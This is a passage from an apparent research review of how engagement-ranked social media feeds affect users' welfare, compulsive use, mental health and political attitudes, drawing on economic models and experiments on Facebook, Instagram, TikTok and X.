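Making visits longer can also drive users away over time. Suppose a change raises time per user by 5 percent but drives away an extra 1 percent of users every quarter. Revenue is about 4 percent higher in the first quarter, so a team that ran a month-long A/B test would launch the change. By the fifth quarter, revenue is lower than it would have been without the change, and by the ninth, the losses have erased all the earlier gains. Clickbait causes the same problem over a shorter period, since a click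 counts as a success even if the viewer leaves in disgust a few seconds later.

There is little sign that toxic posts work this way. In the browser experiment, the drop in engagement held steady for six weeks, with no indication that people were growing to like the cleaner feed. On Nextdoor, where the filter also stopped notifications about offensive posts, the researchers followed 40,000 users for 200 days and again found no significant change in visits.

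Like the A/B tests described earlier, these experiments could miss a benefit that appears only when everyone's feed changes. For example, people who had stopped posting to avoid abuse might return. Treated users in the browser experiment wrote less toxic posts, so the improvement might also spread to other users. A firm would have to change the feed for a whole city or country to find out, and it would lose revenue during the test if the benefit didn't appear.

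A firm's incentive to show harmful posts also depends on how users pay, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) show with a simple economic model in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*. Suppose an app is worth $10 a month to a user, and harmful posts reduce that value to $8 but lengthen the user's visits by a tenth. If the app is free, the user stays because it is still worth $8 to them, and the firm sells a tenth more ads. If the firm relies on subscriptions, the most it can charge falls from $10 to $8, so it has a reason to remove the posts.

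A subscription raises the internalized share, because harm to the user lowers what the firm can charge. The model's result holds only without network effects, which arise when people value an app because others use it. Someone whose friends are all on one app may keep paying for it even as it gets worse. A subscription alone also doesn't help people who are harmed but don't subscribe.

In 2026, Meta launched Meta One, a subscription that sells extra tools and AI features. In the second quarter, its apps' revenue from sources other than advertising, including subscriptions and paid WhatsApp messages, reached $1 billion for the first time, while advertising brought in 59 times as much.

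## Compulsive use and harm to users

A feed algorithm infers what people want from their behavior, but people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may wish someone would move the bowl out of reach. The empty bowl looks the same either way, so a host who always refills it will sometimes make things worse while trying to please.

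Economists call the host's reasoning revealed preference, because it treats a choice as evidence of what the chooser wants. A firm reasons the same way when it takes longer visits as a sign of happier users.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the chip problem simply, by splitting the user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the user's welfare in the model consists only of the reflective self's gains and losses.

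Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, a quality the researchers call "moreishness".

At first the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of them costs the user W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

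session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its posts more moreish without making them any better.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (p) | Posts per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
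| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, as the user stays away | 0 |

From the first row to the third, visits get 30 percent longer and welfare falls by 60 percent. A product team that saw only visit length would launch each of these changes until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the user with no gain.

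Better posts lengthen visits too. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.92, the user also sees 13 posts per visit, but welfare rises to 6.5. The firm can't tell from the number of posts seen whether it has improved the feed or made it harder to stop using.

Moreishness isn't always bad either, since a gripping post may also be a good one. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.7 when p is 0.5. Visits then lengthen from 10 posts to 11, and welfare rises from 5 to 6. If v keeps rising at that rate, welfare falls once p passes 0.5, but visits keep lengthening to a maximum of about 19 posts, where welfare is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to a point, and the firm doesn't know where that point is.

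The platform in this model tries to maximise welfare but goes wrong because it can only observe behaviour, so even a firm with perfect incentives could make this mistake. A firm that sells advertising has less reason to correct it, because it can also earn money from ads in the second phase of a visit, when each post is a delegation error.

The model may be too optimistic in assuming that the reflective self foresees how long a visit will last. Under this assumption, nobody expects to lose by opening the app. In economic models, a *naive user* ignores a platform's harmful effects when deciding whether to join it. With p at 0.9, a user who overlooked the second phase would open the app, see 19 posts instead of the expected 10, and lose 4.

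### How much use people would rather avoid

The two selves are a device for reasoning, and the model doesn't estimate how much of anyone's scrolling is unwanted. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this with a 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

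The researchers define addiction as a combination of self-control problems, where people use something more than they would have chosen in advance, and habit formation, where using it today increases demand for it later. They ran a separate randomized test for each.

To test self-control, the researchers let one group set daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. Nobody was paid to set one. Even so, 78 percent of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than the control group, a drop of 16 percent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always stuck to their plans would have no reason to pay for a tool that only takes options away.

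To test habit formation, the researchers paid another group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, the group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is more than twice the effect of the limits because of habit formation. Overuse today increases use tomorrow, so someone who stopped overusing the apps would gradually want them less.

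The 22 minutes was measured, while the 48 minutes also depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. Most of the other assumptions the researchers tried gave larger numbers. But the surveys helped people set limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had less effect. The six "social media" apps included web browsers, which people use for many other things.

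People vary widely around this average. In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Before the experiment, about 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

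Participants were also slightly naive about their own behaviour. Those in the control group kept underestimating how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

The 2026 paper puts the welfare loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year each and $20.3 billion a year for all American users. People who spend too long on an app can still be much better off for having it. The paper cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

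Platforms also earn ad revenue from the unwanted minutes. At the advertising rates in the 2022 browser experiment on toxic posts, 48 minutes a day would be worth about $12 a year on Twitter and $70 on Facebook. The comparison with the users' $80 is rough, because the figures come from different years and devices and some of the 48 minutes were spent browsing the web. But it suggests that overuse could be worth nearly as much to a platform with high ad prices as it costs the user.

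Short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020, so these estimates may be out of date. The pandemic had also raised screen time when the experiment began, although the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as conditions changed. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34. The estimate of overuse rose when the sample was reweighted to resemble the American population, but reweighting can't correct for the absence of anyone under 18.

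### Whether feeds change what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's tastes stay the same however much they scroll. The bonus experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since three weeks of lighter use reduced people's desire to use the apps for at least six more weeks. If what people see affects what they want later, an algorithm could raise engagement by shifting users' tastes towards posts that keep them on the app longer, as well as by finding posts that suit the tastes they already have.

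Suppose someone would spend ten minutes a day on gardening posts, month after month. If the feed showed political quarrels instead, the same person would spend only eight minutes a day on them in the first month, but would then get drawn in and spend 15. An algorithm trained to maximise the next response will show gardening, while one trained to maximise engagement over six months will show quarrels, which average almost 14 minutes a day over that time. Nobody at the firm has to want this person to become angrier about politics, because the training rewards whichever sequence of posts leads to the most use.

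The available evidence supports parts of this argument. The habit formation experiment showed that use can increase later use. The Chinese experiment with sleep reminders showed that changing a tiny part of a feed could alter what people watched for weeks, but the researchers think the algorithm had mainly identified tastes people already had. Neither experiment found a working feed that steered users' tastes because doing so was profitable. X's published scoring formula wouldn't directly reward such steering, since it has no term for what the user will want next month. Long A/B tests could still have a similar effect if a firm keeps the changes that raise use several months later.

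It is also hard to say when a change in taste harms the user. Someone who discovers jazz through a feed and now listens every evening has formed a habit too. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit formation can reflect learning that benefits the user, and that it does the most damage when it compounds a self-control problem.

### When nobody wants to quit alone

People can also be stuck on an app without any failure of self-control. A student may open Instagram exactly as often as she planned to, but plan to use it only because all her friends are there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they wish didn't exist.

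In 2023 they tested for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then repeated the question, asking students to assume that the other participants at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would need, or would pay, to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including their own.

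Students had a financial reason to answer truthfully. The researchers would draw a random offer and carry it out only if the student's earlier answers implied they would accept it, so a student who overstated their price risked losing a good deal.

| Average valuation of four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
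| Quitting when others have also had an offer to quit | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The usual way to value a free product is to ask what people would need to give it up, and by that measure both apps are worth a good deal to their users. But that question compares having TikTok with being left out while everyone else has it. The last question compares having TikTok with a campus where nobody does. The difference between the answers is the cost of being left out:

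cost of being left out = payment needed to quit alone + amount users would pay for everyone to quit

For TikTok this is $55 + $24 = $79 over four weeks, and for Instagram it is $53. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was users' most common main reason for staying, given by 40 percent of TikTok users and 76 percent of Instagram users.

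Students who didn't use the apps were even keener to see them shut down. Among them, 83 percent would pay to shut down TikTok on their campus for four weeks, and 56 percent would pay to shut down Instagram. This harm is an externality, because it falls on people who have never been customers and so can't punish the firm by leaving. Users caught in the trap don't leave either, because leaving alone would make them worse off.

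The researchers repeated the study with map apps, which should do little harm to people who don't use them. Students put a large positive value on keeping maps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. This makes it less likely that the social media result came from the form of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies.

The dollar figures are still uncertain for two reasons. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. The group shutdown also required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence, so doubt about the shutdown may have made the estimates of that value too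 high.

A month's break on one campus also differs from a world without the app. About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on TikTok when asked about the campus shutdown, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 percent and 57 percent. The estimated share of users in a trap therefore depends a lot on the question asked. The gap between quitting alone and quitting together is large for both apps, and is better supported than any estimate of that share.

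Ranking may worsen such a trap by making the app more absorbing or by reminding people of what they are missing. But the experiment didn't vary the ranking, and an app that showed posts in chronological order could also trap people if all their friends were on it.

### What happens to people who quit

Researchers have also paid people to leave social media and directly measured how they felt, rather than what they would pay. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which took place before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app in question. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. Meta collaborated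 on the study, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta did not publish another deactivation study of its own.

At the end, participants said how much of the time over the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured the effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

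Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, enough to reach the 51.6th percentile. Averaged across the two apps and three questions, the effect was equivalent to 3.8 percent of people changing their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

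Women aged 18 to 24 gained much more from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, or roughly a move from the 50th to the 54th percentile. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. These comparisons weren't planned in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. Still, the finding for young women matches a concern many people had raised before the data came in.

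Phone records from some of the participants who quit show that those who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about life offline. It mostly compares Instagram with other phone use, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. If those are just as bad for people, quitting Instagram would do little good even if Instagram were harmful.

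Quitting alone may also bring less relief than quitting together. Someone who deactivates for six weeks while their friends stay on the app avoids whatever it does to its users, but suffers the harm of being left out that Bursztyn and colleagues measured. Researchers have used Facebook's early history to study what happens when an app arrives in a whole community.

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges whose access hadn't changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes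 lasting differences between colleges and national trends that affect all of them equally.

They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they equate with a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent. The effect was about 22 percent as large as the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

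The harm appeared to be greatest among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that social comparison was the likely cause, and they found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use caused the harm.

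A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the two groups of colleges would have changed in the same way without Facebook. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, argues that this is more believable if students' mental health was similar in both groups beforehand. It may not have been, because Facebook started at Harvard and didn't choose its next colleges at random.

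Braghieri and colleagues partly addressed the problem by allowing colleges that got Facebook early to follow a different steady trend from those that got it late. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, and found that longer exposure was associated with worse mental health. That comparison doesn't require the colleges to be similar, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the assumption that the blog post questions.

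### The case for doubt

One reason to doubt that social media has wrecked people's mental health is that these effects are small. A move from the 50th percentile to the 52nd is hard to notice. The average psychological treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did. In the digital addiction experiment, cutting use by almost an hour a day improved concentration and reduced distraction, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

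The sceptic can add that smaller experiments have exaggerated the effect. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people stayed off social media for at least a week. Their combined estimate was 0.11 standard deviations, nearly twice the new result for Facebook. The individual estimates ran from 0.02 to 0.47, and both extremes came from samples of around 150 people, which are small enough for chance to change the estimate greatly.

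Participants in all these experiments also knew whether they had quit, so some may have reported feeling better because they thought they were supposed to. The 2020 study reduced this problem by having the control group also quit for a week, but couldn't eliminate it. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited to the 2020 study completed it. Those who wouldn't give up Instagram for $25 a week may be the ones it affects most, for better or worse.

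These objections limit what one can conclude from the averages, but a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to some users. If leaving an app did nothing for 19 people in 20 and improved the mood of the other by 1.2 standard deviations, the average effect would be 0.06 standard deviations. The experiments don't show this pattern. Effects in the 2020 study didn't differ significantly between people who started in a better or worse emotional state, or between heavier and lighter users. But with effects this small, it is hard to identify the few people who account for them, even in a very large trial.

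Small effects can also add up across a population. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among American college students over the past two decades. They describe the assumptions behind this estimate as relatively strong, one of which is that a website from 2005 had the same effect as the apps people use now.

Another objection is that unhappy teenagers may use their phones more because they are unhappy, in which case heavy use and low mood would go together even if the phones did no harm. Most of the research consists of correlations, which can't settle this. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions compared with their experimental results, and some had the wrong sign. Following the same people over time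 didn't fix the problem. This undermines much of the evidence that critics of social media rely on, and it equally undermines the use of weak correlations as proof that the apps are safe.

Most experiments and natural experiments, which avoid reverse causation, find that social media harms mental health. Makarin and Mandile (2025) review causal research in *Social Media and Mental Health* and conclude that the harm appears across platforms, methods and periods. They still advise regulators to be cautious, because users also get a large consumer surplus that addiction only partly explains.

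There is less evidence about minors, the age group people worry about most. The digital addiction and deactivation experiments included only adults, and the Facebook study was about college students. Younger people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, as the 2026 paper on digital addiction notes, but they may also benefit more from the entertainment and social contact. The same paper cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggesting that restricting phones in schools can improve pupils' well-being or academic performance. But taking away phones removes messages, games and distraction in class along with the feed, so an improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

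### Separating the algorithm from the app

Nearly all of this research estimates the effect of a whole app, not of its ranking algorithm alone. Paying someone to leave Instagram removes the algorithm, but also the photos, messages from friends, like counts and notifications. A firm that replaced its ranked feed with a chronological one would change only part of the app.

Facebook's arrival at the colleges suggests that an app can do harm without ranking, because the site had no feed during the study period. If Braghieri and colleagues are right, being able to see everyone else's social life was enough to make some students depressed. A ranked feed could make this worse by choosing the most enviable posts, or better by showing people something other than their classmates' parties, but the college study doesn't show which.

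One study, Mandile's *The Dark Side of Social Media* (2025), does try to isolate the algorithm's effect on well-being, using Instagram's 2016 switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one. Mandile compares members of a long-running Dutch survey panel who had an Instagram account with those who used only other social media, before and after the change. Teenagers' mental health got worse on Instagram relative to the comparison group. Mandile finds that less stigma or a greater willingness to report problems doesn't explain this, and that the likely reason is again unfavourable comparison with others.

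This is the most direct evidence that ranking itself harmed users, and it concerns teenagers. But it comes from one platform in one country, and accounts were not randomly assigned. Teenagers who chose Instagram may have fared differently from those who chose other apps even without the ranked feed. Instagram also made other changes that year, including launching Stories, photos and videos that disappear after a day, in August 2016, two months after the ranked feed reached everyone. Comparing Instagram users with everyone else will tend to capture the effects of both.

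The toxicity experiments described earlier test a narrower change, because they removed only toxic posts and left the platforms' ranking in place. The later experiment is the only randomized test discussed here that both changed what was in people's feeds and measured their mental health. It found that removing toxic posts did harm, although most people would expect it to help. The participants were adults using desktop computers, whose experience may be very different from a teenager's on Instagram.

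Interviews with teenagers suggest that a better test should look for repeated exposure to the same kind of material. *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* (University of Bristol, 2026) draws on conversations with 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK, who showed interviewers their TikTok and Instagram recommendations. The paper argues that policy has concentrated on access, harmful content and screen time, and has overlooked how recommendations cause this repetition. Interviews with 27 people can't establish how common or harmful it is. But if repetition is the problem, measuring total screen time, as most studies do, will miss it, since two teenagers can each spend an hour on TikTok and see very different things.

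Lawyers and juries have to make the same distinction between an absorbing app and a harmful design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose a feature in advance. Some features make an app so enjoyable that people want to allow themselves more time on it, while others make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds raise viewing time, but a firm could tell them apart by letting users turn features off and seeing which ones they reject.

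## Effects on public discussion

Someone who decides that a feed is bad for her can delete the app, and the firm then loses the ad revenue she brought in. But much of the harm to public discussion falls on people who don't use the app. If a feed makes voters angrier at one another, or more likely to believe a false story about a vaccine, their neighbours are affected whether or not they have an account.

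A user who quits an app still bears the harm it does to public discussion. Suppose an app worsens the politics of a town of 100,000 people, at a cost of $10 a year to each of them, or $1 million in total. A user who quits still bears nearly all of her $10, so she has little reason to quit over it. If 1,000 users quit on principle, the firm loses about $66,000 a year at Meta's average ad revenue per daily user, so it internalizes less than 7 percent of the cost. Residents who never had an account can't add to the firm's loss by leaving.

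The size of the harm depends on whether ranking changes what people see and whether that changes how they think and behave. Researchers have much stronger evidence for the first effect than for the second.

### What engagement ranking selects

Angry posts often get a lot of engagement, but people may see them because they follow angry accounts, not because an algorithm promotes them. To separate these explanations, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two timelines for each person.

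In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both timelines in random order. For each one, they said what emotions its author was expressing, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

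| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with newest-first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own opponents | −0.17 |
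| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

All these differences were statistically significant. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' anger, partisanship and hostility, the results were similar. Ranking made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms want people to enjoy themselves and come back.

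The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to read and rate every tweet, while ordinary users scroll past many of them. But each person rated both timelines, so differences between people can't explain the results.

Ranking also changes whose posts users see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and newest-first feeds of several hundred American users in the summer of 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 percent less often in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27 percent more often and those from entertainment accounts 21.5 percent more often. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3 percent.

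### What users say they want

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. But when asked what they wanted to see, participants in the Milli audit rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using people's broader values. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed, and the researchers checked which of those posts X promoted into the ranked feed.

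The researchers measured the match between a user's values and the posts with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30, but X's choices among those accounts' posts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

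Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. X's scoring formula weighted replies heavily, so a Democrat who argued with a conservative post could expect to see more posts like it. The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8 percent) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

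X's ranking may also have promoted conservative posts to everyone, which would suit Republicans better regardless of replies. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* claimed more than the data showed, because the researchers measured values, not provocation. A post praising tradition can clash with a reader's values without being meant to annoy anyone. However, X's former head of product has said that angry replies spread ragebait, which makes the researchers' explanation more plausible.

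### Ranking by stated preference

Ranking posts by what users say they want seems an obvious remedy. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. They then built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

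This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

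A reader's stated preferences cover only what is good for her. If she says she enjoys seeing her opponents insulted, a feed based on her stated preferences will keep showing her insults, which harms her opponents. Using stated preferences can therefore correct delegation errors that harm the user without reducing the harm to others.

Milli and colleagues also tested a version that used hostility to break ties. If a user wanted to see 14 of the 20 tweets, this version dropped the hostile ones first to get down to ten, instead of choosing ten at random. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. Feeds may therefore be able to protect other people while still giving users most of what they want, because users are often indifferent between a hostile tweet and a civil one.

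The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen half of them. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side, which readers might welcome. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reranks feeds by users' stated values. Quoted in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), he shares the worry that the extension could produce feeds that do little more than echo users' tastes.

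### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

A newest-first feed isn't always more wholesome than a ranked one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw a newest-first feed, while a comparison group kept the usual ranked one.

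Users with the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, and Fortune (2023) reported that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reported that hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half. But on both platforms, users with the newest-first feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed.

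Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later disputed this last result in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group did not see the feed Facebook normally ran. Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election.

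If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the ranked feed without them would still have shown about 22 percent less of it than the newest-first feed, a little over half the original difference. This estimate is rough because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge in false stories after the election could also have hidden some of the measures' effect.

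Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the original project, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform under study could change its algorithm to improve its image, though they have no evidence that Meta did so.

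Both sides of the dispute agree that firms can use ranking to reduce misinformation if they choose to. But Anthony Paik, one of the critics, told University College Dublin, where a co-author works, that firms "may not have financial incentives to do so".

### Whether a different feed changes minds

The dispute is mostly about what people saw, but Guess and colleagues also measured political knowledge and attitudes. After three months, they found no significant change in knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization (dislike of people in the other party). A companion experiment cut posts from politically like-minded sources by a third and found no significant effect on polarization either.

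Some effects of the newest-first feed may have offset others, however, because it showed Facebook users fewer slurs but more content from unreliable sources. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower change, moving only hostile political posts and leaving the rest of the feed in order.

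During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the posts participants normally saw.

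After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group did. In another, it added hostile posts collected from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the study 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more. These effects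 on anger had faded by the final survey.

About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the margins of error are wide, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees. Oddly, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91 percent reduction, possibly because the inserted posts were more striking than the usual ones.

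The researchers found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts, so a calmer feed might cost the firm nothing. However, people whose feeds had less hostile content reposted 0.46 percent of posts, against 0.74 percent in the control group, and the rate rose when feeds were more hostile. A larger study might show that hostility earns some engagement, as an experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook did.

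### Switching an algorithm on and off

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual ranking by switching some users from the ranked feed to a newest-first one and others from newest-first to ranked. In 2023, X let users choose between the two. About 76 percent of the participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent had chosen newest-first. The researchers paid each person to use one of the feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

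The experiment compares people who switched between the newest-first and ranked feeds with people who kept the feed they started with. It makes this comparison separately for each starting feed.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
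| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Only the first four effects in the "switched on" column were statistically significant. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25 percent thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

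A move to the right is relevant here because people who have never opened X live under the governments its users help to elect. The move isn't in itself a harm, and readers will judge it according to their politics. The feed's tilt may not reflect Elon Musk's wishes, since earlier research found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before he bought the company.

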